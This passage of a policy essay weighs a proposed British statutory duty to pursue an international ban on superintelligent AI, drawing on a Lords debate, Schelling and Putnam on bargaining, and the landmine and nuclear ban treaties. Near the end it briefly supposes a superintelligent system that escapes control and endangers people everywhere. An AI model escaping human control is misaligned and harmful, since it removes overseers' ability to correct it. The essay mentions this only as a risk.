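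### The Lords debate on a moratorium

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer with support from ControlAI, had called the January debate to ask whether the government would propose an international moratorium. He argued that countries had agreed on arms control during the Cold War and could do so again. His more original example was the rule that scientists may not experiment on human embryos more than 14 days old. Mary Warnock's committee proposed it in 1984, when, Hunt said, nobody could keep an embryo alive for more than two days. Britain made it law in 1990, and Hunt thinks the legal certainty helped British researchers.

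The embryo rule is a good precedent for legislating before a technology exists. It is a weaker precedent for a treaty, because it spread through national laws and guidelines and no government expected to gain military power by breaking it.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, preferred the example of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it on the first day, but it did not reach every UN member until 2009. He was wrong to tell the House that every country had signed within two years. The protocol is still an encouraging case, because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. The chemical companies could also sell substitutes, whereas AI companies would have only less capable systems to sell.

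Clement-Jones also argued that the policy of regulating AI where people use it would fail for a system more intelligent than its regulator. Nobody could control such a system's use sector by sector, he said, so the law had to apply before anyone built it.

The sceptics opposed a moratorium for different reasons. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, objected in principle and wanted the minister to confirm that the government would not suppress ASI, because people have a deep need to inquire and discover. Lord Patel thought that moratoriums don't work and that Britain should cooperate with countries already regulating AI, such as South Korea and Australia. Lord Markham thought ASI would be easy to hide and expected the first country to build it to win everything. He worried most about a moratorium that bound only the West. This is a strong argument against Britain stopping alone, but Hunt had asked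 about an international moratorium, and a country that fears losing a winner-takes-all race has a good reason to want everyone else to stop.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, made the objection that has held up best. She thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States under Trump would be more likely to obstruct one than to help. Ten months later Trump was discussing AI safety with Xi, but neither was offering a moratorium.

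### What a law adds to a promise

In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel admits that his bill may not deliver an agreement on its own. He makes the more modest claim that it would force the government to "reckon with" the threat. A duty to seek a treaty should be judged partly on whether it would do that.

Eight people became Home Secretary between July 2016 and September 2025, and a new one can drop a predecessor's diplomatic project without telling anyone. A statutory duty would pass to the next Home Secretary and give officials a reason to keep working on definitions and a draft treaty when ministers lost interest. This could be valuable if opportunities come suddenly, because a government that began drafting only then might miss its chance. Trump, for example, told the United Nations that he would encourage AI and not "rein it in" (Mint, *'Russia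 hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*), then promised guardrails less than two months later.

A duty gives less protection against a change of government, since a new majority can repeal it, as one did with the duty to negotiate for child refugees.

The British draft would also make ministers publish their negotiating objectives. An MP who asks what Britain would accept in a treaty on ASI now has no document to consult. Ministers can publish an aim without revealing the least they would settle for, although negotiators often object that publicity helps the other side. The European Union published its main directives for the Brexit talks and still kept its tactics private.

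The duty's value as a signal to other countries would depend on how it became law. If Burnham's government adopted the bill, foreign governments would learn that British ministers wanted a ban. If Parliament imposed it on reluctant ministers, foreign governments would learn that Parliament wanted a ban but the ministers responsible for negotiating it did not, and they might expect Britain to give up easily. A domestic ban is a more convincing signal in either case, because British companies lose something under it.

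### Would tied hands help a negotiator?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by having less freedom. If a government is free to make concessions, the other side will wait for them. The negotiator can refuse convincingly if a law forbids the concessions and the other side can see that the legislature will not change it in time.

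In a 1988 article, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains with other governments and also with the people at home who have to approve the result. A government's "win-set" is his term for the range of agreements that those people would approve. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set can therefore get a government better terms, but it also makes failure more likely.

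Suppose treaties are rated from 0, meaning no limits on AI, to 10, meaning a complete ban with inspectors everywhere. Suppose also that the United States would accept anything up to 6 and Britain anything from 2 upwards, so they could settle anywhere between 2 and 6. If a British law forbade the government from accepting anything below 5, they would have to settle between 5 and 6, which would mean a stricter treaty. If the law forbade anything below 7, they could not agree on a treaty.

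Clause 32 of the British draft would probably not have this effect, because it doesn't clearly forbid the Home Secretary from signing something weaker. It requires the Home Secretary to keep looking for an agreement, which could weaken Britain's position. A house buyer whose bank refuses to lend more than £300,000 may persuade the seller to lower the price. But the Home Secretary would be more like a buyer who lets the seller know she has to find somewhere this month, and who will probably pay more as a result.

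Schelling's other condition is also missing, because a British government with a majority can change the law within weeks, and foreign diplomats know it. The US Senate constrains a negotiator much more, because a President cannot make 67 senators vote for a treaty. Even a real constraint may not help much. In *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a collection of case studies that Putnam co-edited, Peter Evans concluded that leaders seldom constrained themselves deliberately and seldom gained much when they did.

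The drafters could get closer to what Schelling described by forbidding ministers to ratify any treaty that permitted ASI. A minister could then refuse a clause permitting ASI and blame Parliament. The rule would also rule out some agreements, including ones that might have led to a ban later.

The objection that a duty makes Britain look eager for a deal is therefore sound in theory. Boris Johnson made a similar objection in 2019, when he called the Benn Act the "Surrender Act" because it stopped him threatening to leave the EU without a deal. But looking eager did not stop him agreeing a revised deal on 17 October, less than six weeks after the act became law. Nobody can know whether he would have got better terms without the act.

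Showing eagerness for a treaty may also weaken Britain's bargaining position less when every country would receive the same thing. A government that feared ASI would want the ban for its own safety and would not need concessions from Britain to sign, but one that didn't fear ASI might well demand them. The United States could, for example, ask Britain to drop its tax on large digital companies in return for attending talks.

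Critics can also point out that a minister could satisfy the duty with empty meetings. The Shenzhen summit, for example, produced a promise of guardrails without specifying any, and a Home Secretary could describe a similar promise as progress. If the government published its objectives, MPs could at least compare such a promise with them.

### What would Britain have left to trade?

If Britain banned ASI before the talks began, it could not offer to give up ASI in return for anything. States without nuclear weapons faced this problem after they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

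Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, wants Britain to ban ASI first and then build a coalition. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues, much as Sobel does, that no state gains from a technology nobody can control. If he is right, Britain loses nothing of value by going first, but his argument will not persuade a government that expects to be able to control ASI.

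Some historical evidence supports going first. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the convention banning them opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then violated it on a huge scale, so Nixon's example helped to obtain a treaty but did not secure Soviet compliance. Nixon also led a superpower, whose restraint mattered to its rivals. Few of the largest AI training runs take place in Britain, so a British promise to stop would win few concessions from China.

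Britain has other things to offer. Its AI Security Institute has model-testing experience that many governments lack, and it coordinates a ten-member network on evaluating advanced AI, which includes the United States, the EU and Canada. Britain could also invite foreign inspectors into its own data centres to try out the methods a treaty would need. It could still offer all of this after a domestic ban, and a trial inspection would be easier to arrange in a country that had already promised to stop.

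### The landmine ban

Middle powers have sometimes made treaties without the strongest states. By May 1996, governments negotiating by consensus in Geneva had only tightened the existing rules on landmines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Austria supplied a draft, and supporters of a ban met in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. At the final negotiations in Oslo, governments could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, so none had a veto.

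In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and the right to delay parts of the ban for nine years. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign the treaty. Russia and China did not sign either. A total of 122 states signed in December 1997, and the treaty entered into force in March 1999.

The Mine Ban Treaty did a lot of good without the great powers. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. Even the United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines, although President Biden approved sending some to Ukraine in 2024. By then casualties had risen above 6,000 a year, partly because of the wars in Ukraine and Myanmar. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they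 fear an attack by Russia, which never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine.

Britain would not need permission from the United States or China to start a treaty on superintelligent AI. It might also find partners quickly, since the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI in September 2026. But they did not ask for a ban, and neither the United States nor China joined them.

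The comparison fails because a partial treaty would achieve less for ASI than for mines. A country that gives up mines makes some fields safer even if its neighbour keeps them, but if 150 countries gave up ASI and the United States built one that escaped control, people in all 150 would still be in danger. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer parallel. Its supporters completed it in 2017 by much the same method, and more than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons and the treaty has not removed any warheads.

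A coalition to ban ASI could have an advantage that the landmine and nuclear campaigners lacked. Some middle powers make things that American and Chinese AI companies cannot easily replace, such as the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits and the South Korean memory that AI chips need. If the Netherlands and South Korea joined a ban, they could refuse to supply anyone outside it. That is hard to imagine at present, because both countries depend on the United States for their defence. The Dutch government already restricts exports of chipmaking machines to China, but largely at Washington's request.
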